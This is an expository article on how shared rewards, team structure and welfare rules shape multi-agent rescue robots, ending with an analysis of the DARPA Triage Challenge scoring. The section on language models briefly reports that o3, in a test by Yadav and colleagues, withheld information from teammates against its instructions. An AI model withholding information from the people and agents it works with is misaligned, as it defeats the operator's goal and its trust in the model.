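
Coordinating the teams took few messages. On average, the agents in split teams tried to send about 77 messages per step, and only two or three of those concerned the teams themselves. The paper gives this share as about 1%, but its own counts give 3%. On maps with little radio capacity, the teams used the radio only for these messages and shared news of fires and civilians by shouting.

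Luck also affects the scores a great deal, because a fire that the trucks barely contain in one run can destroy the city in the next. Independent agents in Kobe scored between 41% and 57% in five runs of the same program. The split teams' advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the fluid teams' advantage over independent agents narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052). The researchers also used these six maps to choose settings such as team size, so the results may overstate the split teams' performance somewhat. Under the competition's ranking rules, the split teams would have tied for third place among the 2013 finalists.

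## What agents learn from a shared reward

In the simulated cities, programmers wrote the rules the agents used to choose their tasks. Robots can also learn such rules through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The simulated rovers learned this way and did better with difference rewards than with the team total. Many current methods nevertheless give every robot the same reward and change how the robots learn from it.

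### Training several robots together

A robot's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action, given what the robot has observed so far. Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard way to train the policies of a team:

1. The robots act together in a simulator. The program records what each robot observed and did, and the reward they all received.
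2. A separate neural network, called the critic, uses information about the whole team to estimate how much reward to expect.
3. The program compares the result with this estimate. The difference is called the advantage.
4. If the advantage is positive, each robot becomes more likely to repeat what it did in that situation. If it is negative, each becomes less likely to.

The robots need the critic only during training. Afterwards, each robot acts on its own observations, so the team can keep working without a link to a central computer.

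A critic still doesn't separate each robot's contribution from the team total, which was the problem with the rovers. If the critic predicts five rescues and the team makes seven, every robot gets an advantage of +2, including one that drove in circles.

### When one robot stops contributing

Suppose robot 1 has learned to rescue four people through a doorway, and robot 2 has learned nothing yet. If robot 2 stands still, the team rescues four people. If it moves at random, it has a 10% chance of rescuing one more person and a 50% chance of blocking the doorway, which prevents one rescue. The team's average falls to 3.6 rescues. Robot 2 may therefore learn to stand still, although with practice it could rescue three people elsewhere and raise the total to seven.

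Sunehag and colleagues described this failure in 2017 and called it the "lazy agent" problem. The name is a little misleading, because at its present skill level robot 2 lowers the total when it tries. Much like the drone and the crawler, the team is stuck because it would have to pass through a worse plan to reach a better one. A robot rewarded only for its own rescues would keep moving, since it would earn 0.1 on average instead of nothing, but it would also keep blocking the doorway.

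### Splitting the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to learn a separate value for each robot's action and to require that these values add up to the team's expected reward:

Q(a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂).

Each robot's part depends only on what that robot observes and does. After training, each robot picks the action with the highest value in its own part.

If robot 1 rescues four people by working and a trained robot 2 rescues three, splitting the shared reward gives working a value of 4 for robot 1 and 3 for robot 2, and gives waiting a value of 0 for both. Robot 2 no longer gets credit for its partner's four rescues while it waits. Blocking the doorway still counts as a loss, as it should, but the split helps robot 2 connect that loss with the doorway. Robot 2 can then avoid it and keep searching.

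But a sum can't represent every team problem. In the two-site example, site A has six people and site B has two. If the robots try all four combinations equally often and the program finds the parts whose sums fit the results with the least squared error, each robot's part is 4 for A and 2 for B.

| | People rescued | Sum of the two parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Both at A** | 6 | 8 |
| **One at each site** | 8 | 6 |
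| **Both at B** | 2 | 4 |

Although they have learned from the team total, both robots go to A and save six people, as the self-interested robots did. Practice on different combinations could produce different parts. If the robots had mostly practised one of the two ways of splitting up, the parts would favour that split.

QMIX (2018) replaces the sum with a more flexible function. *DC-Ada* cites it as a method that divides up the team's value while each agent still chooses its own action. The team's value can depend on the agents' values in complicated ways, but it must never fall when one agent's value rises. QMIX still can't represent the two-site example, where A is the better site for robot 1 only if robot 2 goes to B, because each robot's values ignore its partner's choice.

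### Using one judgement for every robot

Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization (MAPPO, 2022), a widely used newer method, applies the same advantage to every robot instead of dividing the team's value among them. It also limits how far each policy can move in one update. With a typical setting, MAPPO stops rewarding further change once an action's new probability rises above 1.2 times its old probability after a good result, or falls below 0.8 times its old probability after a bad one.

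Wijesundara and colleagues argue that learning from a shared reward is fragile in teams. Suppose robot 2 opens the right door while robot 1 is trying something new, and the rescue fails. The advantage is negative, so robot 2 becomes less likely to open the door. If this happens often enough, robot 2 almost never opens the door and has little chance to discover that opening it was useful. MAPPO's limit on policy changes doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the update from lowering the action's probability further and does nothing to raise it again.

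A related method, MASPO, adds a penalty of (r − 1)² for large changes. As r approaches 0, that penalty approaches 1, so a strongly negative advantage can outweigh it. Wijesundara and colleagues propose a method called MARS, with the penalty

r + 1/r − 2.

At r = 0.1, MASPO's penalty is 0.81 and the new penalty is 8.1. At r = 0.01, they are about 0.98 and 98. Both methods also multiply the penalty by a weight, so the important difference is that the new penalty has no upper limit. Driving an action's probability to zero can therefore never be the best choice in a single update.

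The researchers tested the methods on 47 tasks with ten training runs each. In PaxMen, four to six agents start in the middle of a maze and must spread out along its corridors to collect dots. They can't communicate, and each sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself. Two agents in the same corridor waste effort, much as two robots at site A do.

| | MAPPO | MASPO | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search and Rescue** | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
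| **PaxMen** | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| **RWARE (warehouse robots)** | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The scores are scaled from 0 to 1 within each task, so 0.98 doesn't mean that the agents found 98% of the targets. In the main comparison, MARS had 80 rounds of tuning per task while the other two methods had 40, because MARS has one more setting to choose. Still, the gaps in PaxMen and the warehouse are large. All three methods used the same reward rule, so a team that learns badly from a shared reward may need a better learning method before it needs a different reward.

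### Changing one robot at a time

Robots can also learn from a shared reward by taking turns. *DC-Ada* starts with four robots that run the same trained policy but have different sensors. The policy stays fixed, and each robot gets a small program that adjusts its sensor readings before the policy uses them. To improve one robot's program, the method runs a short trial with the current version, then tries several random changes while the other three robots keep their programs the same. If the best change raises the team's reward by more than a set margin, the robot moves its program in that direction.

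With teammates' programs fixed, the difference between two trials estimates how much the robot's change adds to the team total. Luck could still hide it, so every trial starts from the same situation and uses the same random numbers. Suppose the team's reward varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two independent runs then has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. If the shared random numbers give the two results a correlation of 0.9, the variance is

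4 + 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.8,

so a tenth as many trials give the same precision.

The robots need to share only one number per trial, the team's reward. But nobody can rerun a real disaster with the same random events, so this kind of comparison should be done in a simulator. By default, the trials also last only a quarter as long as a full run, so a change that helps a robot find people late in the mission might look useless.

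*DC-Ada* compared this method with four alternatives, giving each 200,000 simulated steps. The method most clearly improved map completion when the robots' sensors differed greatly. In search and rescue, no method was best on every measure, and simply rescaling the sensor readings was competitive. Robots can therefore learn from the team's reward with very little communication, but the rescue results don't show that doing so is worth the extra trials.

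### Smaller teams within a group

If a reward shared by everyone is hard to learn from, designers can share it among fewer agents. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) divides a group into teams and gives each agent the average reward of its team.

One of their tests was Cleanup, a six-agent game with a river and an orchard. An agent earns one point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples grow only if the river is clean enough. The researchers trained each arrangement eight times, for 160 million steps per run.

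| Who shares a reward | Typical division of labour | Apples for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | One cleans, five pick | Few |
| **Three teams of two** | Two clean, four pick | Most |
| **Two teams of three** | Two clean, four pick | Most |
| **All six** | Four clean, two pick | Fewer than with teams |

The six agents with a shared goal were trained on exactly the measure the researchers used to compare the arrangements. Surprisingly, agents trained on only part of that measure scored higher. Under the shared goal, all six would earn more if two of the cleaners picked apples instead, but the agents failed to learn this better division of labour.

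Radke and colleagues attribute the better results to clearer roles within teams. Noise in the reward may also matter. In the earlier example with two search routes, a robot had to try each route 32 times for every teammate whose results affected its reward. By that estimate, an agent needs 64 trials with two teammates and 160 with five. Averaging the reward instead of adding it up doesn't change these numbers, because it shrinks the agent's own effect and the noise equally. But in smaller teams, the reward leaves out some of the benefit of cleaning, because other teams eat some of the extra apples. Medium-sized teams may have done best because they balance these two problems.

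The arrangements also differed in how they spread the work. With three teams of two, one team typically picked apples while members of the other two teams cleaned. Two teams of three reached the same total more evenly. A designer who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either arrangement, but the difference could matter if the teams had different owners.

The group had only six agents, all trained with the same learning method, which is too little evidence to conclude that rescue robots should always work in twos or threes. Rescues are also just as valuable to the designers when another team makes them, unlike apples.

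### Helping agents from another team

Radke and colleagues also had 30 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. An agent that helped lost 1 point, and its partner gained 2, 5 or 10. Each agent could see which team its partner belonged to. When the partner gained 5 or 10 points, agents earned about as much under every division into teams as they did as one team of 30, and more than they did as 30 separate individuals.

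With five teams of six, the agents always learned to help their teammates. They learned to help outsiders when help was worth 5, but not when it was worth 2. This is odd because a team in that game loses a point when one of its agents helps an outsider, and gets nothing in return.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit and ν the chance that the partner is a teammate. Helping a teammate adds b − c to the team's total, and helping an outsider subtracts c. For an agent that can't tell which it has met, the average gain is

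ν(b − c) − (1 − ν)c = νb − c,

so helping pays if ν is above c/b. With five teams, ν was 0.2, and with b = 5 the threshold is also 0.2. The agent would be indifferent. (The paper gives a higher threshold, 2c/(b + c), because it halves the gains among teammates but counts the losses to outsiders in full.) Since the agents in the experiment could recognise outsiders, they still had a reason to refuse. Radke and colleagues compare their behaviour to reciprocity between human groups, but they didn't test that explanation.

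Radke and colleagues suggest letting agents pursue several goals at once, so designers don't have to choose between a team's reward and everyone's. For example, an agent in a group of six with teams of three could give equal weight to its own reward, its team's average and the group's average. An apple it eats would then count for 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/2. A teammate's apple would count for 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6, and an outsider's for 1/18. In the terms used earlier, the agent would have an altruism weight of 1/3 for teammates and 1/9 for outsiders.

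### Rewards that differ from the goal

A robot sometimes serves the team's goal better when it is guided by a different reward. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues separate the reward that judges the team from the reward that guides each agent. If the team's own reward is among the candidates for guiding an agent, the best candidate can't be worse than it. But searching for a better one takes computing time that the agents could have spent on planning.

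The researchers tested whether the benefits of the search outweighed this drawback. In one task, two agents moved around a small grid with a shelter at the bottom and food at the top of one of five corridors. Gathering food earned the team a point. The shelter had a 30% chance of breaking at each step, and the team lost a point for every step it was broken. The best strategy was for one agent to stay and repair the shelter while the other gathered food.

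Each agent's guiding reward was the team's reward plus

θ × (1 − 1/t),

where t is the number of steps since the agent was last in the same place. A positive θ rewards an agent for going somewhere it hasn't been recently. The agents started with θ = 0 and adjusted it according to how well the team did.

This bonus helps because the agents can plan only a few steps ahead. The food is at least six moves from the shelter, so an agent that looks four steps ahead from the shelter can't see any benefit in leaving. A small bonus for visiting new places gives it a reason to leave. In most runs, one agent learned a slightly positive θ and went for food, while the other kept θ near zero and stayed close to the shelter.

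In the other task, two agents had to trap a prey in a corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Liu and colleagues compared three arrangements in both tasks.

| | Shelter and food | Catching the prey |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate learned rewards** | Best | Second |
| **One learned reward for both agents** | Second | Best |
| **The team's reward alone** | Worst | Worst |

Learned rewards performed better at every computing budget tested. Having the agents learn separate rewards was more useful when the task had different jobs than when it was to catch the prey, where both agents did much the same thing.

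Learned rewards helped because the agents' planning was limited. At the greatest planning depth in the shelter task, agents with the plain team reward divided the work at least as clearly as those with learned rewards. A guiding reward therefore mainly makes up for poor planning, and a robot with a better planner may not need one. The agents also had a perfect model of how the grid worked, which no rescue robot has.

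### What rescue simulations reward

The Search and Rescue task used by Wijesundara and colleagues gives one point for each newly found target, split among searchers who find it at the same moment. The split keeps a joint find worth one point to the team, so a team trained on the total gains by spreading out. Without it, a joint find by two searchers would be worth two points, and they could learn to travel together. If each searcher learned only from its own share, however, the split would be an equal-share rule and could draw searchers to the same targets.

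The points for finding a target also shrink steadily during a run, to about 0.75 a quarter of the way through and almost nothing near the end. This encourages speed, but it also builds in a judgement about how much a late rescue matters. If most people under the rubble would survive for the whole mission, a team trained this way would put too little effort into finding the last of them.

*PA-SaR* rewards a robot for victims newly found by anyone on the team, for finding all of them and for the area the robot has explored itself. It subtracts points for collisions and for each step. The researchers settled on this reward after two earlier versions failed. The first penalised the robot for entering dangerous areas and fire, and the robot became inactive, which is a reasonable response because staying put avoids most dangers. A later version gave a bonus for each new place and a penalty for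 running out of time, but the penalty was the same whether the robot had explored most of the map or hardly any of it.

The final version gives feedback on exploration at every step. Let E be the share of the map the robot has explored, and let Ω = −w(1 − E), with Ω set to 0 when the run ends. At each step the robot receives the change in Ω (ignoring discounting). Suppose w is 10 and the robot starts with nothing explored. If it explores 60% of the map, it receives 6 points during the run and 4 at the end. If it explores 20%, it receives 2 and then 8. The total is 10 in both cases, so these points don't change which behaviour is best, but they do speed up learning. A separate bonus for the area explored by the end makes exploring 60% better than exploring 20%.

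That bonus counts what the robot has explored itself, even if a teammate has already been there, so in a team it could reward two robots for searching the same rooms. The final test doesn't show whether this happens, because it used one robot at a time, which had to find six victims on each of 250 maps.

| | Found all six victims | Recorded collisions per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
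| **Learned policy** | 43% | 117.7 | 12 ms |
| **Learned policy with a safety check** | 30% | 0 | 40 ms |
| **Conventional planner** | 94% | 0.2 | 274 ms |

The reward penalised collisions, but the learned policy still caused more than a hundred per run. A penalty only weighs collisions against other rewards, and training may not get even that balance right. The safety check replaces commands that look unsafe. It eliminated the recorded collisions, but the robots completed fewer searches. The conventional planner took much longer per decision but was far more successful, so these results give little reason to prefer a learned policy for this task.

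### Finding people and getting them out

All these rewards concern search, and a team can get better at searching without saving more people. *PA-SaR* tested this with teams of four robots that used planners instead of learned policies. In a test that counted only finding people, the team found every surviving victim in 91.7% of runs when a central supervisor assigned areas to the robots, 75.9% when the robots shared their observations but chose for themselves, and 50.5% when they had neither a supervisor nor shared observations.

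In a separate test, people also had to reach an exit, and only one of the four robots could lead them there. The supervised team again explored faster, but it rescued an average of 2.21 out of ten people, compared with 2.83 for the unsupervised team. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but the rescue robot only took on rescues of victims it had seen itself, so the other three robots' discoveries didn't lead it to anyone. A reward for detections would have scored the supervised team higher, even though it rescued fewer people.

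How a robot leads people also affects how many it rescues. In another test with four rescue robots, those that always headed for the exit rescued an average of 2.34 of ten people. Robots that sometimes approached a person first and led only when that person was keeping up rescued 3.08. A reward for reaching victims would not reflect this difference, because people still have to follow the robot out after it reaches them.

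### Language models with a shared goal

Teams of language models usually receive their goal as an instruction, and the reward plays no part while they work, so their failures differ from those of the robot that learned to stand still. When o3 withheld information against its instructions in the test by Yadav and colleagues, nothing in the game had trained it to do so. Its policy didn't change between rounds, so dividing the team's value into parts would not have helped during the game.

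A model in that test failed at its assigned goal, which is different from choosing between its own payoff and the total. Suppose two models control rescue robots, and one keeps a map to itself. If the operator told both to save as many people as possible, that model has failed at its task. If the operator offered each a bonus for its own rescues and left the choice open, keeping the map may be the best response to the bonus, and the operator should change the bonus first. If a test mixes the two situations, the operator can't tell whether to fix the model or the bonus.

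## Whose welfare is counted, and how it is added up

An operator who tells a team of robots to save as many people as possible counts each trapped person once and leaves out the robots and the medics who follow them in. Designers have to decide whose welfare counts before they can add it up. They also have to decide whether to add it up at all, because there are other reasonable ways to combine payoffs.

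### Scores, survivors and medics

In the two-site example, site A has six people and site B has two. Suppose each robot now gets full credit for everyone rescued at its site, even if the other robot is there too.

| | Robots' scores | Sum of scores | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both at A** | 6 and 6 | 12 | 6 |
| **One at each site** | 6 and 2 | 8 | 8 |
| **Both at B** | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 |

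The sum of the scores is highest when both robots go to A, although two more people survive if they split up. This happens because the sum counts a person twice if two robots are at the site, not because the robots are selfish. Each would give up its own points to raise the total. Weighting the scores by each robot's value can also make the total rise while fewer people survive.

Robots that search together can count the same casualty twice. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania team of drones and wheeled robots that finds casualties and examines them from a distance. If a ground robot sees someone within 2 metres of a casualty that a drone has already recorded, the software treats the two sightings as one person. This prevents most double counting, but it could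 also count two people lying side by side as one.

Hughes and colleagues want to save as many lives as possible without risking the lives of first responders, and these two aims can conflict. Suppose a casualty is inside a damaged building and two medics are outside. If the medics go in at once, each has a 5% chance of dying in a collapse, and the casualty has a 60% chance of surviving. If they wait for a robot to check the floors, each medic's risk falls to 1%, but the casualty's chance falls to 45%.

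When all three people are counted, the expected number of survivors is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.60 = 2.50 if the medics go in and 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.45 = 2.43 if they wait, so they should go in. Under a rule against any avoidable risk to medics, they should wait. If the delay lowered the casualty's chance of survival only to 55%, waiting would give 2.53 expected survivors, and the medics should wait under both rules. If only the casualty were counted, they should go in whether the delay lowered that chance to 45% or 55%.

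Chemical hazards strengthen the case for waiting. Tucker (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, quotes an Air Force researcher who wants to send robots first when there may be dangerous chemicals, so that the medics don't become casualties too. A dead medic can't treat anyone, so medics' safety matters even to an operator who counts only the casualties' welfare.

### The town and the village

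Suppose eight people are trapped in a town and two in a village. Plan 1 saves all eight in the town and nobody in the village. Plan 2 saves five in the town and both in the village. The table compares three ways of combining the results for the two places.

| | Plan 1 (8 and 0) | Plan 2 (5 and 2) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 8 | 7 | Plan 1 |
| **Minimum** | 0 | 2 | Plan 2 |
| **Product** | 0 | 10 | Plan 2 |

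Using the minimum means judging a plan by the place that does worst, and is often called the egalitarian rule. Auctions that minimise the longest trip apply the same idea to robots' routes. The product is called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in a theory of bargaining in 1950. Nash welfare has little to do with the Nash equilibrium.

The minimum and the product can rank plans differently. Suppose plan 3 saves seven people in the town and one in the village, and plan 4 saves three in the town and two in the village. Plan 4 has the higher minimum, though it saves four fewer townspeople and only one more villager. Plan 3 has the higher product, 7 to 6. The product rises when one place gains by a larger factor than the other loses. Going from plan 4 to plan 3 multiplies the town's survivors by about 2.3 and halves the village's.

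Both rules depend on treating the town and the village as the units that count. If each of the ten people counts separately, with 1 for survival and 0 for death, the sum doesn't change, but the minimum and the product are 0 under both plans because somebody dies in either case. Boundaries can matter too. If the town is counted as two districts and plan 2 reaches only one of them, the minimum over the three places is 0 under both plans. Redrawing a district could therefore change where the robots go, though not under the sum.

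The minimum and product rules have another problem when nobody can reach one of the places. If both villagers are beyond help, the minimum and the product are 0 whatever happens in the town, so a program that used either rule alone would rank saving eight townspeople no higher than saving none. Designers can fix this by programming the robots to compare plans by their next-worst place whenever the plans tie on the worst one.

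Choosing the outcome with the least inequality can be even worse. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, compares an outcome in which two people lose 1 and 2 with one in which each loses 3. By the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, the second outcome is better, although both people are worse off. A rescue team that minimised inequality between the town and the village could achieve a perfect score by abandoning both.

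Robots also need more information to maximize the minimum than to maximize the sum. A robot can calculate its marginal contribution to the sum without knowing about rescues at distant sites, because those cancel out. To calculate its contribution to the minimum, it has to know which site is doing worst. That contribution is usually zero if the robot works anywhere else, so a robot that learns from it would get very little feedback.

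Agents that divide up work by making deals need a new test for which deals to accept. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) explains that the usual tests lead to Pareto-optimal outcomes, which are typically not the best for the worst-off. For example, Plan 1 is Pareto-optimal because saving anyone in the village would mean losing someone in the town.

### Should the numbers count?

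The usual argument for plan 1 is that each death is equally bad, so more deaths are worse than fewer, and a rescuer who can prevent only one of two bad outcomes should prevent the worse one. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects this argument. He imagines having a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each.

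Part of his argument concerns friendship:

1. If David is a friend and the five are strangers, it isn't wrong to give David the drug.
2. Liking someone doesn't cancel a real duty to others. An army doctor who holds the drug for five soldiers can't give it to a friend instead.
3. So there was no duty to save the five in the first place.

Taurek also asks what anyone could say to David if David owned the drug. If told that five deaths are worse than one, David could ask whom they are worse for. They are worse for each of the five, but his own death is worse for him. Nobody suffers five deaths, just as nobody has a migraine because many people have mild headaches. Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than one if they were equally valuable to him, but he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and he doesn't think separate people's losses add up. If all six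 were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each a 50% chance, and he would do the same for fifty people against one.

Some people reject the first premise and think it would be wrong to save David. Others accept it but deny that it shows what a rescuer with no friend among the six should do. They can hold that people may give extra weight to themselves and their friends, and that rescuers should save the larger group when nobody has such a reason.

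Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that saving the larger number gives everyone equal weight. Each person counts for one, so five count for more than one. This answers Taurek's point about losses, because five deaths can matter more than one without anyone experiencing all five.

Parfit's view fits a rescue team better. Robots have no friends among the victims, and a public rescue service has obligations to everyone in its area, so it resembles the army doctor more than the private owner of a drug. The robots' designers also choose a policy in advance. Suppose the six people had to choose one before learning who would need the whole supply. Saving the greater number would give each of them a 5/6 chance of survival, compared with 1/2 for tossing a coin. Each would therefore have a reason of their own to choose it, one that doesn't depend on adding up different people's losses.

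This argument from ignorance is weaker for the village. Its residents know that they live in the smaller place, so they can predict that a team which always maximises the sum will tend to leave them until last. A lottery could give everyone the same chance of rescue. If plan 2 is equally likely to reach any five of the eight townspeople, choosing plan 1 with probability 3/11 and plan 2 otherwise gives all ten people an 8/11 chance, or about 73%. The lottery saves about 7.3 people on average, about 0.7 fewer than always choosing plan 1.

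If plan 2 always reaches the same five townspeople, those five are safe under both plans, so the choice is between the other three townspeople and the two villagers. Taurek sets aside cases where the groups overlap and admits that it isn't obvious how his view applies to such cases.

### What has to be comparable

Economists who study social choice ask which rules are possible given what is known about each person's payoff. Hall and colleagues start with three conditions on how a designer ranks outcomes:

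- If everyone does better under one outcome than under another, the designer ranks it higher.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people do under those two outcomes.
- If one outcome ranks at least as high as another under a series of estimates that get closer and closer to the true payoffs, it also does so under the true payoffs.

Designers can easily break the second condition by rescaling payoffs. Suppose one plan makes two people wait 2 and 4 hours, another makes them wait 4 and 2, and a third makes both wait 3. A designer divides each person's wait by the difference between that person's longest and shortest possible waits, and then adds the results. The first two plans tie. If the third plan's waits change to 1 and 8 hours, the first plan beats the second by 1.33 to 1.67 (lower is better), although neither has changed. (Hall and colleagues use these numbers for abstract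 costs.)

With at least three possible outcomes, any ranking that meets all three conditions can be written as a formula that uses only the individuals' payoffs. The designer still has to choose the formula, and the choice depends on how far one person's payoff can be compared with another's.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) reports a theorem by Shilov and colleagues (2025) about the first two conditions. Depending on what designers can compare, no rule, exactly one rule, or only a limited set of rules meets both. If they can compare each person's gains with that person's other gains, but not with anyone else's, Nash welfare is the only rule that meets both. This is the weakest assumption under which any rule does.

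Plans 3 and 4 show why. Suppose the village reports points instead of lives, ten for each person saved, and nobody outside the village knows the conversion rate.

| | Plan 3 in lives (7 and 1) | Plan 4 in lives (3 and 2) | Plan 3 with village points (7 and 10) | Plan 4 with village points (3 and 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 8 | 5 | 17 | 23 |
| **Minimum** | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| **Product** | 7 | 6 | 70 | 60 |

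The change of units reverses the ranking under the sum and the minimum. It multiplies both products by ten, so the ranking under the product stays the same. The sum requires a common unit, so that a gain of one means the same for everyone. It doesn't require a common zero, since adding 100 points to the village's result under every plan would not change the ranking. The minimum requires designers to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much.

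Nash welfare needs a benchmark for each individual, from which to measure gains. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) writes it for two agents as

(V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂),

where V is what an agent gets from a joint plan and d is its benchmark, such as what it would get without an agreement. The choice of benchmark can change the result. Suppose plan 1 saved one villager as well as all eight townspeople. Measured from zero, plan 2 would still have the higher product, by 10 to 8. But if the town's own fire crew would have saved four people without the robots, the town's gain is four under plan 1 and one under plan 2. The products are then 4 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 2 = 2, so plan 1 is better.

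Hall and colleagues apply the same three rules to solar power. When a local grid can't take all the electricity that households produce, the operator must cut some of it. The operator can minimise the total cut, minimise the largest cut to any household, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts accepted from each household, which is the same as maximising their product. The first rule wastes the least energy but may shut one household out completely, which the third never does.

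It is hard to compare how much a kilowatt-hour matters to different households, which is a good reason to consider Nash welfare for the grid. Survivors are easier to compare because they can be counted in both the town and the village. All three rules therefore make sense for the rescue, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. Designers who choose the minimum or the product for a rescue need a moral reason, such as a duty to serve every community.

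### Five weights in the DARPA Triage Challenge

Real rescue objectives often combine lives with other measures. The DARPA Triage Challenge was a three-year competition, run by the US military's research agency, for robots that find casualties and assess their injuries. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, the final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. The casualties were actors and manikins. The robots weren't allowed to touch them, so medics had to provide any treatment.

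The best four teams in a set of tests of single skills went on to rounds in which robots and medics worked together. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) gives the score for these rounds as

100 × (0.20 × L/N + 0.25 × S₁ + 0.25 × S₂ + 0.15 × S₃ + 0.15 × E/H).

| Weight | What earns points | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **20%, casualties treated (L/N)** | The share of casualties who would otherwise die during the run that a medic reaches in time | Everyone else's treatment, including injuries that threaten a limb or eyesight |
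| **25%, rapid location (S₁)** | Finding casualties early in a 25-minute run | How urgently each one needs help |
| **25%, rapid triage (S₂)** | Putting casualties in the right one of five categories, with more points in the first 15 minutes | How dangerous a wrong category is |
| **15%, evacuation priority (S₃)** | The share of casualties given the right one of four priorities | How far off a wrong priority is |
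| **15%, evacuation bonus (E/H)** | The share of the first 4 to 12 evacuation seats assigned to top-priority casualties | Who would gain most from leaving early |

Within each part, the score is a sum that counts every casualty equally. A team gets no extra credit for reaching a remote building whose occupants would otherwise be helped last. The rules address safety mainly through fixed limits. For example, the run ends if a robot collides with a casualty, however many points the team could still have earned.

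Only the first 20 points depend directly on medics reaching people in time, so a team can score higher while fewer people are treated. This example uses two invented teams and ten casualties who would die without treatment.

| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated in time** | 9 of 10: 18 points | 6 of 10: 12 points |
| **Rapid location** | 50%: 12.5 points | 70%: 17.5 points |
| **Rapid triage** | 40%: 10 points | 60%: 15 points |
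| **Evacuation priority** | 60%: 9 points | 60%: 9 points |
| **Evacuation bonus** | 50%: 7.5 points | 50%: 7.5 points |
| **Total** | 57 | 61 |

Team Y wins even though it treats three fewer people in time. If the two teams had tied, DARPA would have compared their points for location, triage and evacuation priority, without considering how many casualties each had treated.

The weights make more sense for a competition than for a real rescue. DARPA wanted to encourage better ways of detecting injuries, but the number of people treated also depends on how fast the medics run and which casualties they choose. Points for location and triage depend more directly on what the robots do, much as difference rewards gave the simulated rovers clearer feedback than the team total did. An operator who used the same formula in a real disaster would be measuring the robots' skill rather than the number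 of lives saved.

### What the scoring encourages robots to report

A casualty's location points depend on when the robots report the find. With 20 casualties, finding one at minute t of 25 earns

(25/20) × (1 − t/25) points.

An immediate find is worth 1.25 points, and a find at minute 10 is worth 0.75. A false alarm loses half as much as a real find would have earned at that moment. If a robot thinks there is a probability p that a shape is a casualty, reporting it raises the expected score when

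p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 1/3. (This ignores a limit on the number of reports.) For someone who may be bleeding to death under rubble, a much lower probability could justify sending a medic to look.

Triage has a similar problem. Suppose there are 20 casualties, ten of whom will die without treatment. At the start of the run, a robot reports on a casualty it thinks has a 25% chance of bleeding to death and a 75% chance of being injured but stable. A medic has time to save this person but will go only if the robot labels them "urgent".

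| | "Urgent" | "Non-urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected triage points** | 1.25 × (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75) = −0.16 | 1.25 × (0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.78 |
| **Expected treatment points** | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 | 0 |
| **Total** | 0.34 | 0.78 |

The "non-urgent" label earns more points, although one in four such people would die because of it. Each team designs its own display for medics, so teams can avoid this conflict by showing the robot's uncertainty alongside its label.

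Tucker describes medics using such a display in a rehearsal by the University of Maryland's team, RoboScout. Two drones and three robot dogs searched a staged 13-vehicle pile-up for ten minutes before two medics went in. The medics' tablets showed a map with red pins for urgent casualties, yellow for less urgent and black for the dead. The medics divided the first patients between them before they started running. In a scheme like this, marking a living person with a black pin could be fatal, but the rapid triage score counts this error the same as any other wrong category.

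In the final, the robots also started searching ten minutes before the medics, but DARPA kept the casualties' conditions unchanged during that time. The head start is realistic if robots reach a disaster while the medics are still on their way. If the medics are already there, some casualties could die while the medics wait ten minutes for a better map.

Teams also got a 15-point bonus if people steered the robots for no more than 40% of the run. With ten casualties at risk of dying, the bonus was worth as much as treating seven and a half of them in time. A team that treated all ten in time but missed the bonus would earn 20 points from these two parts of the score, while a team that treated only three but got the bonus would earn 21. The bonus encourages teams to develop robots that need less supervision, but it doesn't help the casualties in the run being scored.

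### The winning team

Herschbach (2026), also writing for the University of Maryland, reports that RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize and $12,500 for measuring vital signs accurately. It came from behind to beat a team from Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that some teams were very good at finding victims and others at triage, lifesaving or evacuation. When teams have such different strengths, the weight given to each skill can decide who wins.

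According to *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*, UA.News' Polish summary of an Ars Technica report, RoboScout and its medics found all the casualties, while medics working without robots, as a baseline, found about half. The team also identified three people who had seemed stable but were getting worse because of internal bleeding.

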